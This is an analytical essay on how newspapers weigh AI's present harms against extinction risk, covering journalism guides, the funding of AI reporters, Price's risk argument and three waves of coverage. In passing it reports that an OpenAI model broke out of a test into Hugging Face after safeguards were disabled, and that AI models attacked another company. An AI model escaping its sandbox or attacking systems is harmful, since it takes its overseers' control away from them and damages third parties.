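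The third of these needs some adjustment. Kapoor and Narayanan expected company sources to be too optimistic about benefits, but a company head who warns of extinction is admitting to a danger. That person may still be exaggerating how capable the product is, so the advice to find an outsider applies.

Kapoor and Narayanan mention extinction only at the end of the accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, where they write that widely discussed stories about AI wiping out humanity "overshadow current real-world problems" like bias. This is the distraction hypothesis, and they give no measurements to support it.

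Later events have weakened some of the checklist. To illustrate pitfall 7, Kapoor and Narayanan chose a 2021 sentence from the New York Times predicting that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They were right that the article gave no evidence. But the prediction came true when OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after they published the checklist, which shows that a rule against unsupported forecasts will sometimes exclude correct ones.

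Pitfall 1, in which Kapoor and Narayanan discouraged reporters from implying that AI works without someone supervising each step, has a similar problem. The AP's 2026 stylebook has an entry for "AI agent", which *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes as covering systems that people design to act autonomously on their behalf. The AP tells writers to explain what the particular agent does, and an accurate explanation will often have to include that it works without such supervision.

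The guides come largely from the same few people. Kapoor also wrote CJR's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, both Pulitzer Center AI fellows. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Kapoor was a student, summarises the article's advice as resisting hype, questioning the data and looking into companies' labour practices. A handbook for journalism teachers, *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the eighteen pitfalls in full.

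It is also unclear whether the guidance changed what newspapers published. The newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied already gave more attention to bias than to runaway AI, and the study period ended three months before Kapoor and Narayanan published their checklist and more than a year before the AP issued its chapter. The guides may have described a habit that good technology reporters already had.

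### Who paid for what

Large American foundations with an interest in civil rights and democracy have paid for much of the reporting on AI's present harms. The Pulitzer Center lists the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Luminate, the Omidyar Network, the Park Foundation and Humanity AI among the funders of its AI network. Luminate also backed The Markup, for reasons that sound like those of a campaign group. It counted The Markup among the civic organisations with a key role in "advocating for improved accountability at tech platforms".

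In April 2019, before The Markup had published anything, Sue Gardner fired her co-founder Julia Angwin as editor-in-chief. According to Wikipedia's *The Markup*, Gardner said Angwin had fallen behind on hiring and the launch. Angwin wrote to Craig Newmark, the newsroom's largest donor, and accused Gardner of wanting to turn The Markup towards advocacy against technology companies. Gardner denied this, and Angwin returned as editor before the launch.

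Future Perfect's funding does not clearly align with either the near-term or the long-term side. The Rockefeller Foundation gave it initial funding of $380,000 over 14 months, and the foundation's spokesperson talked to Nieman Lab about lifting people out of poverty, not AI. Later donors included Animal Charity Evaluators, according to the effective altruism wiki entry *Future Perfect*.

The main funder of journalism with a connection to long-term risk is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom. Hosts have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, puts the Center's income at about $26 million:

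| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded work on existential risk for years.

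Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center would give $10 million to newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027. The first grants are $250,000 for a team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. The Center had previously committed only about $400,000 in grants over four years, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

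Tarbell's funding covers more than stories about extinction. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the center's priorities, which include lobbying, AI incidents, China, the labour market and AI's "transformative potential". In early 2025, *The Case for Journalism on AI*, written by a Tarbell employee in a personal capacity, gave examples of journalism that had made a difference. They included Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay on the race to "god-like AI" and, on present harms, 404 Media's investigation of a platform whose users had generated images that might count as child pornography.

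The same essay is more open than most grant announcements about what supporters hope to achieve. It argues that journalism can help steer AI development, and says that some grantmakers value one more AI journalist above one more safety researcher. It also insists that journalism differs from advocacy and should start with questions. Both positions could be sincere, because a donor who finds the facts about AI worrying may expect honest reporting to make people more worried.

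AI companies also fund newsrooms. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI has promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute. The programme helps local newsrooms use AI rather than report on it, but an editor whose newsroom depends on the money has a reason to hesitate before investigating OpenAI.

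### Whether the funders bought the frame

The argument over Tarbell became public in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was sending legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. OpenAI objected to how the reporting was funded, not to the reporting itself, and NBC added a disclosure.

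There was a conflict of interest, and readers deserved to know about it. But by Manifund's figures, the Future of Life Institute had supplied less than 1 percent of Tarbell's money. Coefficient Giving matters far more to the wider question of influence.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Tani that the fellows and their host newsrooms had "total autonomy" and that Tarbell never directed assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media confirmed that the fellows answered to the outlets' own editors. Tarbell names everyone who gives it more than $10,000. Newton had worked with Tarbell before "Machine Gods", and Roose said Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions.

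Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is hostile and openly partisan, but it makes a good point about selection that these replies don't fully answer. A panel of judges scores applications for Tarbell's reporting grants, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Choosing which pitches to fund influences coverage, even if the people choosing never touch the copy. Tarbell says it judges fellowship applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. But people disagree about what understanding AI involves, and a judge who expects rapid progress might well think applicants are badly informed if they don't expect it.

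Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, makes a broader criticism, mostly about the people reporters quote. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argues that Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, and that news stories repeat the warnings without mentioning the funding. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work.

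The documentary "The AI Doc" presents the technology critic Tristan Harris as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) points out that his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. Knowing this would have helped viewers judge Harris's position. Money is a weaker explanation for Geoffrey Hinton's position, since he gave up a job at Google to speak freely. Weiss-Blatt also accuses the film of false balance, but that charge assumes a consensus against the pessimists, which surveys of AI researchers have not found.

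There is little evidence on whether funded reporters write differently. Tani judged that Tarbell fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but still advised editors to be wary of the arrangement. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in a review on Manifund, found that fellows read the research and asked more critical questions than many senior reporters. Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so the review came from a supporter.

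Nobody appears to have compared the fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same desk and with the fellows' own work from before the fellowship, so one can only estimate how large the effect could be. Dossier calculates that Tarbell's reporting grants averaged about $7,600 an article. At that rate, $400,000 would have funded roughly 50 articles, compared with the tens of thousands that Allaham and colleagues collected, so the grants cannot have changed the overall mix of coverage. The fellowships might have, at least at specialist outlets, because by one Tarbell writer's estimate in early 2025, only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time, not counting the fellows.

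The Pulitzer Center's programme raises the same concern about selection, because the Center also chooses its fellows and has announced which stories it considers a distraction. From 2026 it requires every fellow to write an "impact plan" and to ask at the start who could use the reporting, including policymakers. Fellows will attend workshops with civil society groups on holding AI companies to account. This brings them closer to campaigning than a placement under a newspaper's own editors would. Like Tarbell, the Center describes its fellows' work as rigorous and independent.

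Critics have begun to scrutinise these donors as well. In April 2026 the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported complaints about The Guardian's ties to the Omidyar Network, including one that a disclosure had left out the size of an Omidyar investment. Some newsrooms have links to both sets of funders. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, for example, has hosted Tarbell fellows, and one of its reporters is a Pulitzer fellow for 2026–27. It is harder to argue that donors determine a newsroom's framing when the newsroom has links to both sets.

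### What reporters say about choosing stories

No survey seems to have asked AI reporters how they divide their time between present harms and long-term risk. The closest source is a set of interviews with prominent AI journalists that Weiss-Blatt conducted and quoted in Freethink. Weiss-Blatt asked why AI coverage had become so extreme, but some of the answers are relevant to how journalists choose stories.

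Ryan Heath, then at Axios, defended negative stories because holding people to account is part of the job: "There's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI." This is a reason to cover harms rather than product launches, and it applies equally to a biased hiring program and to a company that ignores its own safety rules. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. Hao thought the long-term worries grew out of real short-term problems, which would get worse if nobody dealt with them.

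Hao has since helped train other journalists for the Pulitzer Center. According to Nieman Lab, one aim of the training was to get reporters to look beyond ChatGPT to the lesser-known systems that hospitals and police forces use.

The readership figures that reporters have mentioned also don't show an advantage for stories about present harms. A Guardian writer said that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Hogarth's essay was the most-read story on the Financial Times site the day it appeared. Neither example compares stories about extinction with stories about bias, so they show only that frightening stories about the future can attract many readers. At Future Perfect, Piper found that articles on AI did "pretty well", while those on global health seldom reached far beyond about 10,000 loyal readers, though the section kept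 publishing them.

Editors, who decide what to commission and where to put it, are largely missing from this evidence. The Pulitzer Center runs a separate course for them because its executive editor, Marina Walker Guevara, regards them as the "gatekeepers" of accountability coverage. Apart from Angwin, hardly any editors have publicly explained how they ranked one AI story above another.

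## The reasons given for putting present harms first, and the replies

The most influential case for putting present harms first is probably a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, published a few weeks after researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The editors headed it "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives". Its two main complaints, according to Swoboda and colleagues, are that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which suits technology companies, and that it lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

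A week later, the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's report, also carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2023), on students at Stanford and other universities who were preoccupied with rogue AI. Although Tiku was writing news, not opinion, she described extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" without attributing that judgement to anyone. She quoted Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, as saying that "the conversation is just hijacked". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, arguing that the idea of machines destroying humanity was a fantasy and that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

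The charge of distraction goes back to at least 2016, when Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, who had called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school had told Axios much the same. Mollick said people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that there were 1,000 other things to worry about, including jobs and the damage to schools.

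Hanna and Bender compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that could not reason. That description is now badly out of date, and Mollick, who called AI "a superhuman researcher" that had found errors in his sources, does not share it. People can still want more coverage of present harms if they think AI is capable.

### What experts wanted before ChatGPT

Many academics had asked for less talk of superintelligence before any of these articles except Baum's appeared. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future in the summer of 2020, from fields as different as engineering and literature, and asked them which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The scholars complained that the common stories treated AI either as a cure for everything or as a menace, and they blamed the media, science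 fiction and big technology companies. Almost all thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality.

They wanted stories about "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do particular tasks, and about its everyday uses in areas such as farming, manufacturing and postal sorting. One admitted that many of these would be "boring stories". Chubb and colleagues suggest that such stories are scarce because boring stories attract less attention and advertising.

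The scholars asked for coverage of more than harm, though. In almost every interview they wanted stories that explained bias, but almost all also mentioned what AI could do for health, and over half talked about its benefits for art and creativity. One dismissed the threats to jobs and to humanity as "absolute nonsense." An editor who followed this advice would have cut predictions of both mass unemployment and doom, and added positive stories about useful software.

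The interviews covered films as well as journalism, and the science fiction example that came up most was "The Terminator". These interviews are evidence of what experts believed about the stories in circulation, not of what newspapers printed. In British newspapers two years earlier, the most common AI story had been about a company's product. The bigger problem is that the request to stick to narrow AI dates from 2020, when most AI was narrow, so it amounted to asking reporters to describe the technology accurately. The chatbots released since then can write, program and hold a conversation, and a reporter describing them accurately would have to ask what those abilities could lead to.

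### Evidence, victims and accountability

Writers who want present harms to come first usually give some mixture of five reasons: reporters can verify these harms, the victims are identifiable, someone can be held responsible for the damage, talk of extinction benefits AI companies, and attention is scarce. These reasons would justify quite different editorial decisions.

After Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that AI's present harms can be verified, writing that its present risks were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". Hanna and Bender add that much of the research behind warnings about long-term risk is "junk science" because companies keep the details secret. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data but would not let outsiders check the data.

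If the argument for putting present harms first is right, newsrooms should spend their investigative budgets on systems in use and ask for evidence when someone predicts a catastrophe. But they should also ask for evidence when someone predicts that all will be well. Secrecy about GPT-4 stops outsiders from confirming either what it can do or that it is safe, so the lack of proof is a poor reason to tell only one side to stop talking.

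The best reply is that people must act on some dangers before they are verified. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, summarises this argument before rejecting it. On this view, a superintelligent system would act so fast and cleverly that people would have no chance to respond to a disaster, so they would have to prevent it.

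A harm can also be present without being serious. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, published in 2026, describes "privacy panic cycles", in which people feared a new technology, such as the portable camera, and later got used to it. Some current worries about AI may fade in the same way. This reply is weak against an investigation like ProPublica's, which used data on thousands of people's scores and rearrests, but stronger against general alarm about a new gadget. Mollick's worries about jobs are also partly forecasts, so a strict preference for verified harm would exclude some of the stories he wants.

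The argument from victims is about fairness as well as evidence. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker says in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that people in the technology industry seldom have to worry about an algorithm refusing them a job, a loan or parole. Most of the industry's leaders are white men without disabilities. If they choose which dangers the public hears about, they will tend to choose ones that could also affect them. This would justify seeking out people AI has already hurt and giving them some of the coverage that executives now get.

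An obvious reply is that extinction would also kill the people AI is harming now. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes Hinton as saying that people must confront bias and discrimination urgently but that machines replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity". Loi and colleagues answer that rights do not work like quantities. A court that relies on a biased score wrongs the defendant, and a larger danger elsewhere does not cancel that wrong.

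That seems right, but it doesn't put all long-term risk second, because exposing people to danger can also wrong them. A driver who speeds through a village wrongs the people who live there even if nobody gets hurt, and many countries treat this as a crime. If a company is knowingly taking a serious risk with everyone's lives, it is already acting recklessly, even though any harm would come later.

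Loi and colleagues are strongest on accountability. They argue that worrying about superintelligence poses no financial risk to AI companies. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about them. By contrast, a finding that a product discriminates can lead to a lawsuit or a lost contract within months.

In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face, and many reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue". The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that the phrase misdirects responsibility by blaming the software. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place."

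This is good advice for reporters, but it has little to do with which type of risk they cover, because they can name the company that trains a dangerous model as easily as the company that sells a biased one. Accountability is a reason to change how newspapers write about long-term risk, but only a weak reason to write about it less. Some writers use the extinction warnings themselves to demand more of the companies. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the industry leaders who signed the statement really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Current Affairs used the same idea in its headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

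### Whether talk of extinction serves the companies

*Nature*'s editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On this view, the warnings are advertising because they make the companies' products seem very powerful.

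Swoboda and colleagues examined the benefits that companies supposedly get from such talk. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did rise nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have both attracted investors and frightened people. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. Executives are also said to dominate the debate, but academics, politicians and philanthropists with no product to sell signed the statement alongside them.

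This shows that nobody has established the effect, though it could still exist. A company might gain from sounding responsible while legislators are drafting a law.

But companies can also gain from playing down existential risk. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, dismissed much of the talk about it as speculative and wanted the focus on current problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the emphasis on doomsday scenarios at the Bletchley summit. Tiku's report also mentions Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks the fears will hold the technology back. If a financial stake discredits warnings, it should discredit reassurances too. Ball does not regard the warnings as purely cynical and thinks many of the people who issue them are sincere.

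If the charge were true, it would justify telling readers what a source stands to gain and finding another source with nothing to gain. It would not by itself justify dropping the subject, because a claim can serve a source's interests and still be correct. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* mainly criticises the press for hardly questioning where the warnings came from and for assuming that people who make a technology must know best.

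Insiders are the best sources on some questions. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the argument of September 2026, had worked at two leading AI companies. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought Coxon was in a position to report what people there believed. He also thought that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise, and that the media too rarely made the distinction. A reporter could use Coxon as a source on the mood inside Anthropic and ask someone else how likely extinction is.

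### Scarce attention

The argument from scarcity is that time, money and space spent on one danger are not available for another. Brookings, the American research institute, has published a moderate version, in which policymakers should spend most of their time on urgent AI risks because resources are limited, but should also understand the existential one. Mollick takes a stronger view, that if panic about AI settles on the idea that it will kill everyone, people won't be able to discuss anything else.

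Even if attention is scarce in this way, cutting stories about extinction would help only if the space went to present harms, and it might not. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3 percent of the AI articles in the 27-country count, while much of the coverage before ChatGPT was about business and products. An editor who wanted more room for stories about wrongful arrests would gain far more by cutting stories about product launches than by cutting stories about extinction.

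The Future of Life Institute (2018) denied that the two causes compete for a fixed amount of funding. It described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", with different kinds of people drawn to each. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave Tiku a similar explanation. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had taken up theoretical risks because others were neglecting them, as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus. Both organisations have an interest in this answer, but it is plausible for donations, since a donor who fears extinction might never have given money to a campaign against biased mortgage software. It is less convincing for newspapers, because front-page space does not grow with demand.

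Häggström, a mathematician who says his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, explains why attention to AI safety could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics, and vice versa. Suppose both are parts of a larger subject, the consequences of AI for society. If that subject gets a fixed amount of attention, one part can gain attention only by taking it from the other. But news about one part might make people more interested in the whole subject, and if enough of that interest spills over, both parts gain.

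Häggström cites a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after that spring's open letters, though so much else was happening in AI that the letters may not have been the cause. The headline experiment by Hoes and Gilardi is also evidence against the idea that readers have a limited amount of concern to divide among risks.

Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all such demands came from the ethics side. He doesn't conclude from this that the ethics side is to blame for the conflict, because its complaint about being crowded out might be justified. The safety side may have made fewer demands because it felt it was already getting plenty of money and attention, rather than because it was more tolerant.

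### Price's "big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price wrote the fullest reply to *Nature*. He and Matthew Connelly finished a first version, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), within a month of the editorial, and he developed the argument in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The later title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

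Everyday institutions already demand a higher standard of proof from the side whose error would do more damage. Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack would be much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. For Price, this means that someone who wants to set aside a warning of extinction needs a far stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it.

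His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rocket boosters, had argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Managers at NASA were "appalled" by the recommendation to wait, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA engineers, they estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

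Price wants a much stricter standard for AI than NASA's. He suggests that of commercial flying, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction.

Now suppose an editor hears the estimate that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026, that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within ten years. The editor thinks this is probably nonsense. To keep the sum simple, take the risk as exactly 10 percent if Hubinger is right and zero if he is wrong. The risk that remains is then the chance that he is right multiplied by 10 percent:

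| How sure the editor is that Hubinger is wrong | Remaining risk of extinction | Compared with Price's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 100,000 times too high |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 times too high |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times too high |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 10 million | At the limit |

By Price's standard, an editor could forget about the matter only if they thought there was no more than one chance in a million that Hubinger was right. Being 99 percent sure that Hubinger was wrong would not be enough, though most editors would feel that it was. The comparison is rough, because the airline figure is for a single flight and Hubinger's covers a decade, but the gap is too wide for a more careful choice of units to close.

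The principle indicates which risks an editor may not ignore, but not how many stories each deserves. Pandemics and nuclear war would meet the same standard, and they also compete for space on the front page. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* made this point about the extinction statement, arguing that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that in May 2023 a pandemic was under way and the war in Ukraine made nuclear war an imminent danger.

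### Objections to the low bar

Every row of the table depends on Hubinger's figure of 10 percent. Ball thinks it was "plucked out of thin air" and complains that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at it. Loi and colleagues call such figures "false precision". The odds of an AI catastrophe come from asking experts how they feel about something that has never happened, not from repeated trials, as with a coin toss.

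Price replies that rough numbers are normal in managing risk, and that nobody had run large trials of the *Challenger* either. People who have to decide must use the best judgements available, because doing nothing is also a decision. The engineers' rough estimate turned out to be good, since NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, much closer to their 1 in 100 than to 1 in 100,000.

The comparison with *Challenger* favours Price more than it should, as he partly admits. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and it was about to fly, whereas nobody has built the machine that Hubinger fears. Still, the objection leaves the editor with a problem, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can know that it is below 1 in 10 million. The objection does support changing how newspapers report such figures. They should present "more than 10 percent" as one researcher's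 opinion rather than a measurement, and explain how he reached it.

Another objection is known as Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small he thinks the chance is, the mugger can promise a fortune big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. If tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes always count, anyone with a wild enough story can demand attention.

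NASA's figure of a 1 in 100,000 risk to seven people works out to an average of 0.00007 deaths per launch. To keep the average that low with eight billion lives at stake, the risk of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could prove a risk that low, so on this reading the principle would forbid nearly every new technology.

Price agrees that this worry is reasonable in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least 38 percent gave a 10 percent chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is a good reply to someone who accepts those figures, but it doesn't help someone who thinks they are invented, since only the figures distinguish Hubinger from the mugger. This defence against Pascal's mugging therefore depends on the defence of rough probabilities.

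Price's argument also assumes less than the longtermism that Loi and colleagues attack, which holds that the effects of our actions on the far future should outweigh present concerns. Longtermists can multiply even a 1 percent risk by a practically endless number of future people, and the result outweighs any present harm. Price bases his argument on the eight billion people alive now, and he wants a risk to get serious consideration, not priority over everything else.

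An editor could also reply that managing risk is not a newspaper's job. A captain can slow the ship and NASA can delay a launch, but a reporter can only tell people what is going on. Price answers that AI had no institution like NASA's safety committees, so responsibility fell on anyone with influence over the debate, and few have more influence in science than *Nature*. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Britain, for example, has since set up a government institute that tests AI systems, and journalists can ask whether it is doing its job well instead of trying to do that job themselves.

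Newspapers also do both kinds of work in Douglas's comparison. When they accuse a company of selling racist software, they need the caution of a court, because a false accusation could ruin the company. When they pass on a storm warning, they act more like an emergency room. Extinction warnings resemble storm warnings, except that the forecasters disagree, and readers who have lived through several false alarms may stop listening.

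Price's criticism applies more strongly to *Nature*'s editors than to an ordinary technology desk. A desk that assigns four reporters to bias and surveillance and one to long-term risk still covers both. *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about a risk that leading researchers in the field took seriously, and as Price points out, they can't have had the expertise to be sure enough that those researchers were wrong.

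### The view that the choice is false

Several writers think that ranking the two kinds of risk is a mistake. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two groups of researchers have more in common than they realise. They said that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies, because these could shape what happens later, and that people worried about the short term could use the other group's work on forecasting and contingency planning. Price quotes their observation that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that decisions made now limit later choices.

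Others on both sides have made similar arguments. Levine told the Washington Post that racist algorithms and rogue AI both come from AI not behaving as its programmers intended. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in Time, argued that people could worry about doomsday and talk about present harms too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is sceptical about superintelligence but also predicts that work on present problems will reduce longer-term dangers. Its example is a flawed, fairly stupid AI system in charge of nuclear weapons, which could kill millions of people without wanting anything.

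Sætra and Danaher point out that companies routinely manage immediate and long-term risks together. They imagine a chemical manufacturer where one executive worries about spills and another thinks the whole business depends on a fuel it will have to give up. A sensible board would deal with the spills and start planning for the change, with effort proportionate to each risk, rather than ask which executive was right. It could also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now, so taking extinction seriously need not mean spending much on it.

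Some critics reject this attempt at reconciliation. Bender has said that people who campaign on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, because they arrived late and ignored the people already there. Loi and colleagues allow that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but think this fails in practice because longtermists' method of calculation will always rank extinction first. They also say longtermists neglect less direct routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat. This is a fair objection to sharing a budget with a strict longtermist, but it is weaker against Sætra and Danaher, whose method allows the board to rank bias first.

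A newspaper can cover both present harms and long-term risks over a year, and some stories involve both. If a company releases a model without finishing its safety tests, customers may suffer now and the precedent may matter more later. But when the front page has room for only one AI story, an editor may have to choose between a man jailed because of a faulty face match and a scientist who expects the end of the world.

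### When control fails in a real system

When *Nature*'s editors wrote, concern about loss of control rested almost entirely on argument. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 weakens the claim that reporters covering loss of control have nothing to check, because it gave them a real event to investigate, with an intruder, a target and an outside report that OpenAI had commissioned.

The events they could check were still a long way from extinction. According to Mitchell, the engineers had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill everyone, he pointed to this incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether he had any other evidence. An editor who once refused to cover loss of control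 for lack of evidence should now cover the failures that have occurred, but could still reasonably ask how a security breach would lead to human extinction.

The argument from victims weakens only a little. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, but a company with a security problem has less claim on a reporter's sympathy than someone jailed for a crime they didn't commit. A failure that injured people would change this, and it would also count as a present harm.

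The incident does not weaken the argument about accountability. Ball and Mitchell see it as negligence by a company, so for them it strengthens the case for writing about companies instead of rogue machines. One can accept their account and still find the incident alarming, since carelessness by engineers could contribute to a loss of control. The incident also doesn't rule out the suspicion that companies profit from fear, although a story about poor security would be an unusual way to advertise.

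A newsroom would have the same number of reporters even if everyone agreed that AI could escape control, so the argument from scarcity doesn't depend on that question. Weeks after the September warnings, Mollick said journalists were missing what AI is actually doing inside ordinary companies. He was shocked by how seldom he read the views of workers and managers: "It's all tech people talk."

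## Three news episodes compared: 2014–15, 2023 and September 2026

Averages over months or years can hide the days when one subject dominates the news. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity got that kind of attention in 2014–15, 2023 and September 2026. The table briefly answers the same five questions about each episode.

| | 2014–15 | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Remarks by Musk and Hawking | ChatGPT, then an open letter asking for a pause | A resignation from Anthropic, weeks after AI models attacked another company |
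| Who gave the warnings | Famous people from outside AI research | AI researchers and company heads | AI company staff, then their bosses |
| Leading frame | Machines may outgrow their makers | AI is a danger on the scale of nuclear war | Insiders fear what they are building |
| Main reply | It is too far off to worry about | It distracts from present harms | It is a hoax, or it distracts from present harms |
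| How long it lasted | About nine months, on and off | About ten weeks at its height | About two and a half weeks at its height |

The durations are estimates based on the dates of the main warnings and replies, because nobody seems to have counted the stories day by day.

### 2014–15: famous outsiders and film robots

The film *Transcendence*, about a researcher whose mind ends up in a computer, was one of the first occasions for this coverage. To coincide with it, The Independent published an article in May 2014 in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that creating AI could be the biggest event in human history and also the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. In August Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk's comparison of AI to a demon followed in October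 and Hawking's BBC interview in December. In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

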